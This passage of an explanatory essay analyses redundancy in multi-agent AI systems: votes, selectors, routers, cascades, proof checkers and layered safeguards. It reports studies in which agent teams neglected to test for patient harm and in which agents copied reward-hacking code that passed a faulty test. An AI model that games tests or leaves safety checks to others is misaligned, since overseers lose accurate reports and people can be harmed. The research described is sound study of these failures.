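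None of these experiments measures that risk. In all of them, a program fails if its output differs from that of a reference solution to the same specification or problem statement. If the specification were wrong, a program that followed it would still count as correct.

An ambiguous specification is less dangerous if the programs follow different interpretations of it, because their outputs may then differ. The interceptor specification does not say which of two methods the program should use to measure an angle. The two are mathematically equivalent but can give different answers when the program compares numbers with limited precision. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and so counted as failing. Ron and colleagues suggest using such failures to find and repair unclear passages. This will not reveal an ambiguity that every model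 resolves in the same wrong way.

It is unclear how many shared bugs come from the specification. Ron and colleagues blame much of the overlap on hard or ambiguous parts of it. But the most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle, which has only one right answer, so it looks more like bad geometry. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after problems in an earlier experiment, and believed that none of the shared bugs they found came from it. According to The Shape of Code, people often suspect the shared specification, but no known published study tests this.

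One remedy is to write more than one specification. Knight and Leveson describe a project with two specifications, written independently in a formal language and checked against each other before programming began. Another project used three specifications, each in a different language, but one person wrote them all, so the same misunderstanding could have entered every one.

Keeping authors apart can also make errors in the specification harder to catch. Boeing decided against using several versions of the software on its 777 airliner because this would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the engineers responsible for the whole system. Those conversations are an important way to find mistakes in the requirements.

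## What happens when the part that chooses between answers can fail?

Researchers who simulated votes among AI-written programs assumed that the vote itself always worked. A real system needs a component to collect the outputs, compare them and pass one on. This selector may be a vote, a router that decides which model gets the question, a checker or a person. Models can stand in for one another, but the selector usually has no backup, so it is an essential component.

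### How reliable the selector has to be

Suppose the pipeline's cleaning step uses three models that are each right 90% of the time and fail independently. A majority of them is right on 97.2% of tasks. If the voter works with probability v, and the result is ruined whenever it fails, the step succeeds with probability 0.972 × v. This beats a single model only if v is above 0.9/0.972, or about 92.6%. If the voter is less reliable than that, the designer should remove it and use just one model.

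With three models and a perfect voter at every step, the five-step pipeline would succeed 86.8% of the time. If each voter works 99% of the time, the success rate falls to 82.5%, still far better than the 59.0% with single models.

For three models of reliability p, the voter has to work more often than

1 / (3p − 2p²)

This requirement is loosest when the models are right 75% of the time, and even then the voter must work more than 88.9% of the time. So a voter that fails more than one time in nine never helps, however good or bad the models are. Above 75%, the voter must be more reliable as the models improve. When the models are right 99% of the time, the voter must work more than 99.03% of the time, which means it must fail less often than they do.

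A voter that only looks for identical answers, like the one in MAKER, can be ordinary code and will rarely fail. Two good replies to a customer will never be identical, though, so in open-ended work the selector has to judge quality, and it is often another model. Suppose two 90% models fail independently, so that exactly one of them is right on 18% of tasks. If the selector picks the right one with probability q, the step succeeds with probability

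0.81 + 0.18 × q

Choosing between the two answers by coin toss gives 90% accuracy, the same as one model alone. A selector that is right 90% of the time gives 97.2%, the same as a majority vote of three, because the third voter breaks the tie when the other two disagree. The strong AI judges that Hossain and colleagues tested picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, so they would do slightly better. But tasks on which two good models disagree are probably harder than average, so a judge is likely to be less accurate on them than usual.

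Selection is harder when one alternative is weak. If the second model is right only half the time, the first is right and the second wrong on 45% of tasks, and the reverse happens on 5%. Always choosing the first model would then be correct in 90% of these disagreements, so a selector has to be correct in more than 90% of them before adding the second model improves the system's accuracy.

### Von Neumann's unreliable voters

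The mathematician John von Neumann worked out what happens when the voters are as unreliable as the other parts. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures published in 1956, he asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that malfunction at random. One such part, the majority organ, takes three yes-or-no signals and passes on the majority, but with probability ε it passes on the opposite.

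If each incoming signal is independently wrong with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability Θ = 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the organ works on a wrong majority or malfunctions on a right one:

(1 − ε) × Θ + ε × (1 − Θ) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × Θ

A machine can repeat this, with three copies of each stage feeding the next round of votes. As long as the signals start out right more than half the time, the error rate settles at a level that depends only on ε:

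| How often each voter malfunctions | Error rate after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 10.7% |
| 15% | 31.1% |
| One time in six, or more | 50% |

A yes-or-no signal that is wrong 50% of the time carries no information. Von Neumann's limit of one in six is higher than the one in nine above because his voter sometimes malfunctions when the majority is wrong, which makes its answer right. A model, though, is unlikely to correct a wrong report by garbling it.

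The table covers the most favourable case, where the three signals entering a vote should always agree. Von Neumann's construction for arbitrary networks needed voters that malfunction less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of parts with every added stage, so he called it impractical.

In every row the final error rate is at least ε, because the machine cannot be more reliable than the single organ that produces its output. Von Neumann addressed this with multiplexing, which carries each signal on a large bundle of lines. The bundle means "yes" if nearly all its lines do and "no" if hardly any do. At intervals the machine shuffles the lines and takes majority votes among groups of three. If 21% of the lines were wrong, this would reduce the share to about 12%. No single malfunction can then change the message. But the user of an AI system usually wants one answer,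 so something still has to reduce the bundle to a single output.

A remedy that takes fewer resources is to use three voters, one for each copy of the next component, so that a failed voter spoils only one copy. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) analysed this arrangement. In the five-step pipeline with 99% voters, triplicating every voter except the last, which still has no backup, raises the success rate from 82.5% to 84.1%.

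Lyons and Vanderkulk also showed that dividing a computer into smaller and smaller parts, with a vote on each, makes it more reliable at first and then less, because every division adds voters that can fail. Reliability peaks when each part fails about as often as its voter. MAKER could benefit from voting on single moves because its voter was simple code. If the selector is a model that errs 1% of the time, voting on steps that fail much less often than that will add more errors than it removes.

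### Three models reading hazard pages

Tunctürk and colleagues tested both the individual models and the vote in their chemical-hazard pipeline. They gave the three reading models saved copies of the correct pages, so that an error by an earlier agent could not affect the result. They submitted nine substances, including ethanol, nicotine and paracetamol, ten times each to every model. Server errors caused three of the 270 calls to fail, leaving 267. They counted an answer as right only if it contained exactly the hazard statements in the official record.

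No model made a mistake on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The other seven separated the models clearly:

| Reader | Failures on substances with several statements | Estimated overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The estimates assume that 80% of the substances in real use have several statements. The ranges reflect different statistical starting assumptions and do not include sampling error.

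The vote kept each hazard statement that at least two models reported, and it corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. It protected well against errors by Qwen, a small model of the kind that organisations run on their own computers. It could not beat GPT-5-mini, which made no mistakes.

The vote's only failure came from its rule for missing answers. A server error removed Gemini's reply, and the rule then required both remaining models to agree, so a 2-of-3 system became one in which both models had to work. GPT-5-mini reported a hazard statement, but Qwen left it out, so the vote dropped it.

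Tunctürk and colleagues also used the models' separate results to estimate how often the vote would fail. The estimate was 3.6% to 6.2% with a voter that fails once in a thousand tasks, and 8.3% to 10.8% with one that fails 5% of the time, which is about the same as Gemini alone. With a voter that fails 10% of the time, the system would do worse than Gemini. Shared failures mattered much less. Even if all of GPT-5-mini's failures came from causes that affected every model, the upper estimate with the most reliable voter would rise only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because GPT-5-mini rarely failed.

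The 267 calls provide much less information than 267 independent calls would. All of Gemini's failures were on one substance, and Qwen failed all ten times on each of three others. Even if the models' failures were unrelated, there was a 57% chance that Gemini's bad substance, out of the seven, would not be one of Qwen's three. If it had been, the vote would have failed about seven more times, because Gemini returned no statements when it failed and Qwen always left one out.

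When the researchers counted substances instead of calls, the estimated failure rate was 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the vote, so the data cannot show which is more reliable. The researchers also did not choose the substances at random, and the models may have memorized some of the classifications during training. The experiment is therefore more useful for showing how a vote can fail than for estimating how often it does.

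### Choosing a model before it answers

A router sends each question to one model, so the system pays for only one answer. Chen measured how much a perfect router could gain by comparing the best single model with a selector that is right whenever any model is:

| Test | Models | Best single model | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly easier questions | 15 | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| Harder multiple-choice questions | 15 | 85.0% | 97.0% |
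| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% |

The gap on multiple-choice questions includes lucky guesses, which no real selector could recognise.

Chen then built four routers for the mixed questions, and they closed almost none of the gap. The best router predicted the right model from each question's words and subject. It scored 90.6% on questions it had not seen, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. That is 9% of the gain a perfect selector would have achieved, with a 95% interval from −67% to 50%. A more complex predictor scored slightly below the best single model, and another scored further below it than a perfect selector would have scored above it. For the fourth router, Chen gave GPT-5-mini a summary of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, and it sent every question to the best single model.

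Chen's explanation is that when the models disagree, the question contains few clues about which one will get it right. The test was also hard for routers because they had fewer than 480 questions to learn from and the best single model was already within five points of perfect selection. Chen did not train routers on the harder tests, where there was more to gain. A router might also do better on a mix of very different jobs, such as translation and programming, if each has a different best model.

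### When weak models outvote a strong one

A vote can use all the answers, but it counts a weak model's answer as much as a strong model's. Chen simulated a majority vote for each of the 455 possible trios of the 15 models. On average, the vote was 2 points less accurate than the trio's best member on the mixed questions and 10 points less accurate on the harder ones.

Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time takes a majority vote with two models that are each right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent, and models that are wrong on the same task give the same wrong answer. The two weaker models correct the strong one when it is wrong and they are both right, on 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.6% of tasks. They outvote it when it is right and they are both wrong, on 0.9 × 0.4² = 14.4% of tasks. The vote is therefore right only 79.2% of the time.

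The two effects cancel out if the weaker models are each right 75% of the time. In general, two equally accurate weaker models help only if each one's odds of being right are better than the square root of the strong model's odds. A strong model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so the weaker models need odds better than 3 to 1, or 75%. If the strong model is right 99% of the time, the weaker models must each be right more than about 91% of the time.

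For a fairer test of diversity, Chen took six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on the harder questions. A vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average, with the advantage ranging from 1 to 5 points across 60 random splits of the data. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2 points, which could have been chance. Mixing models of similar quality seems to help a little, at least on some tasks.

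### Escalating doubtful answers

A system can also use a cascade, which runs a cheap model first and calls an expensive one only if the first answer looks doubtful. The expensive model works like a standby backup, and the component that detects doubtful answers is the selector.

Suppose the cheap model is right on 75 of 100 questions and the expensive one on 92. If the system sends 25 questions chosen at random to the expensive model, about 19 of them already had right answers, and the total rises only to about 79. If it sends exactly the 25 that the cheap model got wrong, the total rises to 98. The 98 assumes that the expensive model is still right 92% of the time on those 25 questions, which is optimistic because models tend to fail on the same tasks.

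Chen tested a cascade that passed some questions from GPT-5-nano, which was right 74.8% of the time, to Claude Opus 4.8, which was right 92.1% of the time. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the system escalated the questions on which those answers disagreed most. This was 12.1 points more accurate, on average, than escalating the same number of questions at random. When Chen added noise to the measure of disagreement until it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, the advantage fell to 1.2 points. Even without the noise, this kind of selector cannot detect a mistake that GPT-5-nano makes all five times.

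### Proofs that a computer can check

Some tasks have a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer, which removes most of these problems. The clearest examples are proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician or a model writes every step of a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic.

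Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* points out that one wrong step in a proof can invalidate everything that depends on it. In August 2026, dozens of agents running on Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of code and uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. If each accepted theorem independently had a 99.99% chance of being correct, the whole proof would have only about a 5% chance of being correct.

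Every one of those theorems must be proved, but any valid proof will do. The agents worked on a platform from Columbia University that, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), breaks a large theorem into small pieces that people and agents can prove in parallel. If one agent's proof fails the check, another can try, and only time is lost. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the agents would need ten attempts per theorem on average, and allowing up to 142 for each would give a 99% chance of proving all 29,511. Real attempts are not independent, since some theorems are much harder than others, but a low success rate per attempt does not make the finished proof less reliable.

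However, the checker does not organise the work. Anthropic reports that early attempts without the platform failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively.

The company Axiom Math used the same approach on the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems and proved that theorem another way. So a whole line of argument can have an alternative too,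 as long as both prove the same theorem.

### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. Rute (2025) gives the example of a theorem that 1/2 is less than 1. By default, Lean treats these numbers as whole numbers and rounds 1/2 down to 0. The theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem is about 0 rather than 1/2.

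Mistakes like this in an intermediate theorem are usually noticed, because the theorem is useless for the next step. If a statement is false, no agent can prove it. To avoid wasting work, the agents in the Fermat project usually reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false statement that one agent approved after arguing that it held in a certain case. Another agent worked through that case and found a counterexample.

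Nothing builds on the final theorem, so an error in its wording could pass every check. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote the one-line goal, and a separate tool confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that statement. A mathematician can read the line and see that it is right. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check by reading, because its statement depends on definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in any of these could change its meaning.

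The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates one, since fixed, that made Lean appear to accept a bogus proof of the theorem. Anthropic therefore ran the full proof through a second kernel, which other programmers had written in a different language. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another. The experiments with N-version programming suggest that separately written programs share more bugs than one would expect, but to pass both kernels, a false proof would still have to exploit a bug they share.

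## Can adding agents make the other agents less reliable?

The formulas for chains, backup sets and votes treat each component's reliability as fixed. That assumption suits a spacecraft's gyroscope, which works equally well with or without a spare. But adding agents to a team can make the others less reliable, because they may leave a check to a teammate, copy a teammate's mistake or lose information when they pass work on.

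These effects enter the formula for two backups in different places. Let p₁ and p₂ be the agents' reliabilities inside the team, c the covariance of their failures, and h the chance that the extra handoffs needed to run them as a team all work. Then

R = h × (1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) − c)

Suppose an agent that succeeds 90% of the time alone gets an equally good partner:

| What happens in the team | Pair succeeds |
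|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 99.0% |
| Each agent does less checking and drops to 80% | 96.0% |
| The agents copy errors, which makes c 0.05 | 94.0% |
| The team needs a handoff that works 96% of the time | 95.0% |
| All of these together | 87.4% |

Each effect by itself leaves the pair better than one agent, but together they make it worse.

### Sagan's argument about nuclear guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three reasons why more guards could make the sites less secure.

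One is that an extra component can bring a new way for everything to fail, which Sagan calls a common-mode error. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first stops, but it is also another engine that could catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers. One good guard may be enough to stop an attack, but every guard has to be loyal, so the guards are a backup set for fighting and a chain for loyalty. Suppose each guard stops an attack 75% of the time, each has a 1% chance of being an insider, and one insider defeats the whole force. If all these chances are independent, n guards succeed with probability

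0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.25ⁿ)

This rises from 74% with one guard to 95.7% with four, then falls to 90.4% with ten, which is worse than with two.

Sagan's second reason is social shirking: people do less when they expect others to act. In *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, Carroll (2004) describes two pilots who had to identify a pair of helicopters. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects the same problem behind the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, where more than 100 reviewers missed that switches were upside down. That case is weaker evidence, because nobody knows whether fewer reviewers would have noticed.

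Shirking can outweigh the benefit of extra people even if everyone is rational. Suppose a guard values avoiding the effort of checking a gate a tenth as much as preventing an attack. A lone guard always checks. In a group where all behave alike, each guard checks just often enough to leave a 10% chance that none of the others do, since otherwise checking would either always or never be worth the effort. The chance that nobody checks is then 1% with two guards and 7.7% with ten. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic model, also finds that such free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable.

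The third reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they have a backup. Norman's example is drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. An operator who replaces a 90% reliable agent with a 99% reliable pair, and then runs ten times as many tasks, has as many failures as before.

### The case for more guards

Sagan showed that extra guards could backfire, but not that they usually do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that the result depends heavily on how fast each guard's effectiveness falls. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone. Bunn compares this with versions in which each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If the guards' failures are independent, the whole force has these chances of success:

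| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

Bunn considers the multiplying versions more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently think six guards are of some use.

More guards can also make each one more effective. Guards are more likely to fight, and less likely to run away, if they expect to win. A site with more guards can require two people to be present for critical jobs, which makes it harder for an insider to act alone. One traitor is a serious problem when five guards face three attackers, but probably not when there are twenty guards. Bunn proposed settling the question with data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already carry out.

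In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argued that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He separated failures that one component causes in another from failures with a shared outside cause. In AI teams, keeping agents apart can prevent only the first kind. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. With insiders, security fell as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted guards and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the site with little margin if an insider appeared. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions but does not measure how strong these effects are at real sites.

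### Nine agents who could have checked

Researchers can measure such effects directly in AI agents by giving the same task to one agent and to a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues did this with five Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so a program within budget could treat only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. No program could meet both goals, and the researchers measured which one the agents sacrificed.

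In the team version, a manager split the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. No coder backed up another's module, but any of the nine agents could have run the finished program to see how many sepsis cases it missed, so the team had redundancy for that one job.

The second task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles from 90, half of which were misinformation. Again the safety goal conflicted with a business goal, because the misinformation attracted more readers. The table gives the difference between the team's safety score and the single agent's, in percentage points. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught or, in the news task, the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

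| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

Teams did worse in every case, but the size of the gap on one task is a poor predictor of the gap on the other. The strongest model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news.

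To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix harm they noticed. Some agents said that another agent should fix the problem, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and some ignored it. Across all five models, at least one agent noticed harm in only 27% of ordinary team runs on sepsis and 7% on news. If nine agents each had an independent 3.4% chance of noticing harm, at least one would notice it in 27% of runs.

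Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Unlike a tired guard, an agent has no obvious reason to save effort. The coders mostly did what the manager had asked and stayed within their own modules, so nobody took charge of the whole project.

On sepsis, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average. After accounting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so these behaviours statistically explain 84% of it. Most of the reduction came from attempts to fix harm, and testing alone explained about a quarter of the gap. These behaviours were observed rather than assigned at random, and the model that labelled them knew each run's final result, so the 84% may be too high. On news, they explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could be chance. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation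 for the sepsis result but at best a partial one for the news result.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. These are the average gains over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and written specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
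| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal, and could edit any file. Having a safety lead replaces nine possible checkers with one essential one, which would be a mistake if all nine were checking. The written specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and seems to have worked by making them more cautious. Combining the two was also the most effective change when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients.

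Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close it either. So the remedy for reduced checking is to give the check to one named agent with the authority to act on what it finds. On news, however, naming a lead made almost no difference without the written specification. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with models from other companies.

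### Cheating that spreads

Agents that can see one another's work can copy its faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

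When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected by the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Three agents that each cheat 7% of the time, independently, would all cheat on about one task in 3,000. At a rate of 94%, all three would cheat on 83% of tasks, so backups would add almost no protection.

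The 94% and 4% come from teams whose records developed naturally, so some of the difference could arise because cheating was easier on some problems. In a cleaner test, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% cheated |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Luna's 44% is much higher than its 7% when working alone, probably because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without it. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

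Cheats could still do harm after being rejected. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A cheat in the record shows agents a working method and also suggests that cheating is allowed. Rejecting the cheat removes that suggestion, but agents can still see the method.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On the second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

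Warnings helped if they came early. When honest agents in the networks warned that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated despite a warning in the chat if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, though none of the experiments tested this.

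For backups, the simplest way to prevent copying is to hide each agent's answer from the others until all have finished. This doesn't prevent errors that models make without contact, and it stops agents from learning from one another's good work. Starting a fresh agent for each task may also help. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

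### Copies of a step that inherit its mistake

Agents can also share an error without seeing one another's answers if they all receive it from an earlier step. *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's input as the outputs of the agents connected to it plus any feedback from outside. In the paper's example, one agent turns a traveller's request into a structured query, a second searches for flights and a third takes payment. A wrong date in the query spoils every later step, as a wrong web page would in the chemical-hazard pipeline.

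Suppose the query is right 95% of the time, a search agent given a right query succeeds 90% of the time, and the system recognises a successful search. One search agent gives a success rate of 85.5%, two give 94.1%, three give 94.9%, and no number can give more than 95%. The failures of two search agents may look independent if a developer tests them on correct queries. In the full system, both fail on 5.95% of requests, nearly three times the 2.1% expected if their failures were independent, because they receive the same wrong queries.

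As with a shared plan, the remedy is to let each alternative agent start from the original request. If two search agents each write their own query, and all failures are independent, at least one succeeds 97.9% of the time. A checker that compares the chosen flight with the original request could catch the same errors, but one that is given only the query would approve a flight on the wrong date if the query contained that date.

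### What coordination costs

A team also needs steps that a single agent does not: the manager has to divide the work, agents have to pass on what they learn, and something has to combine the results. If the task fails when one of these handoffs fails, the handoff is another essential component. Suppose five agents each do one step of the pipeline and succeed 90% of the time, with four handoffs that each work 98% of the time. The handoffs lower the pipeline's success rate from 59.0% to 54.5%. To make up for this, each agent would have to succeed 91.5% of the time.

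Agents can lose information when they hand work to each other, and the handoff itself adds none. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a theoretical result that a chain of agents with no new outside information cannot beat an ideal single decision-maker who has everything the agents started with. The result does not rule out useful teams, because a real model is not ideal and may do better with less to read. To help, dividing the work has to bring in new information or make each part easier to do well.

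Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured this trade-off for nine models on six kinds of work, including web research, financial analysis and software engineering. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, and gave every design about the same number of tokens. Their revised results cover 260 combinations of model, task and design:

| Design | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification |
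|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers joined at the end | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that discuss their answers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and discussion | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The amplification figures, including the 17.2 for independent agents, estimate from the agents' transcripts how much extra work their errors created, not how many more tasks they failed. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, 1.18 times as often as the single agent, which failed 53.4% of the time. Kim, Gu and colleagues found no clear overall link between the amplification figures and success after accounting for other features of the teams.

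The independent agents were also not a backup set with a vote. The system simply joined their answers together, without comparing them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a similar arrangement, in which n agents do separate subtasks and the result fails if any error survives. If each agent errs with probability p and a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the team fails more often than one agent by a factor of

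(1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ) / p

A team of four agents that each err 10% of the time fails 3.4 times as often as one agent if nobody checks their work. A coordinator that catches 74% of errors brings that factor down to 1.0. The model therefore shows why it matters to check the results before combining them. But in this model the factor can never exceed the number of agents, and the teams in the main analysis had at most four, so it cannot account for the factor of 17.2.

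Coordination helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In financial analysis, a coordinator could send separate agents to study regulatory news, company filings and the effects on operations, and success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a Minecraft planning task, every kind of team did worse than the single agent. Success fell from 56.8% to 28.2% with a coordinator and to 17.0% with independent agents. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although only the third was needed.

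All designs had the same token budget, so teams that used tokens on messages had fewer left for the work. This explains some of the loss, and a team with more tokens might do better. But teams also made coordination errors, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% with a coordinator, 3.2% with discussion and 12.4% with both.

Designers can limit the harm from handoffs by having fewer of them. They can keep closely dependent steps with one agent and divide only work whose parts can proceed separately. When a handoff is unavoidable, passing on the original material with the summary gives the next agent a chance to notice what the summary left out. The engineer Marc Brooker (2019) similarly says that when redundancy is added to a computer system, the added complexity must not reduce availability more than the redundancy increases it.

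## Do several safety layers back each other up?

AI developers usually use several safeguards. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model writes, and monitor accounts for misuse. They hope that one layer will stop what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of nuclear plants, which need to operate reliably but also need surveillance and emergency plans in case normal operation fails.

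In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. Adding a slice helps most if its holes are in different places from the others, and doesn't help if the accident bypasses it.

### Different routes to harm

Two layers can back each other up only if either could stop the same harm. The table groups some of the safeguards described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, by the route to harm that they protect:

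| Route to harm | Layers that could stop it |
|---|---|
| A user asks for dangerous help | Training to refuse, input filter, output filter, monitoring of users |
| An agent takes a damaging action | Limits on what the agent can reach, monitoring of its reasoning, human approval |
| Someone steals the model | Security of the computers that store it |

Layers in the same row can substitute for each other, but every row has to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that someone who stole a model could remove its safeguards. Better filters would not help in that case.

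Suppose three independent filters each miss 10% of dangerous answers, and security fails to stop 5% of attempted thefts. If someone tries both routes and the two defenses fail independently, both defenses hold with probability 0.999 × 0.95, or 94.9%. A fourth such filter raises this only to 95.0%, while a second, independent security layer as good as the first raises it to 99.7%. Counting layers is therefore a poor way to judge a system's safety, because the route with the fewest layers may account for most of the risk.

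### Missed harm and wrongful blocking

Safety layers also make the mistake of blocking harmless content. If any layer can block an output, a legitimate user gets an answer only when every layer lets it through. Like the reviewer at the end of the five-step pipeline, the layers therefore act as backups against harm but as a chain for legitimate use.

Take three independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful outputs and block 2% of good ones. The system can block an output when any layer objects, or it can require two or three objections. The formulas for chains, backup sets and votes give these results:

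| Rule | Harmful outputs missed | Good outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 10% | 2% |
| Three layers, any one can block | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Three layers, two must object | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Three layers, all must object | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

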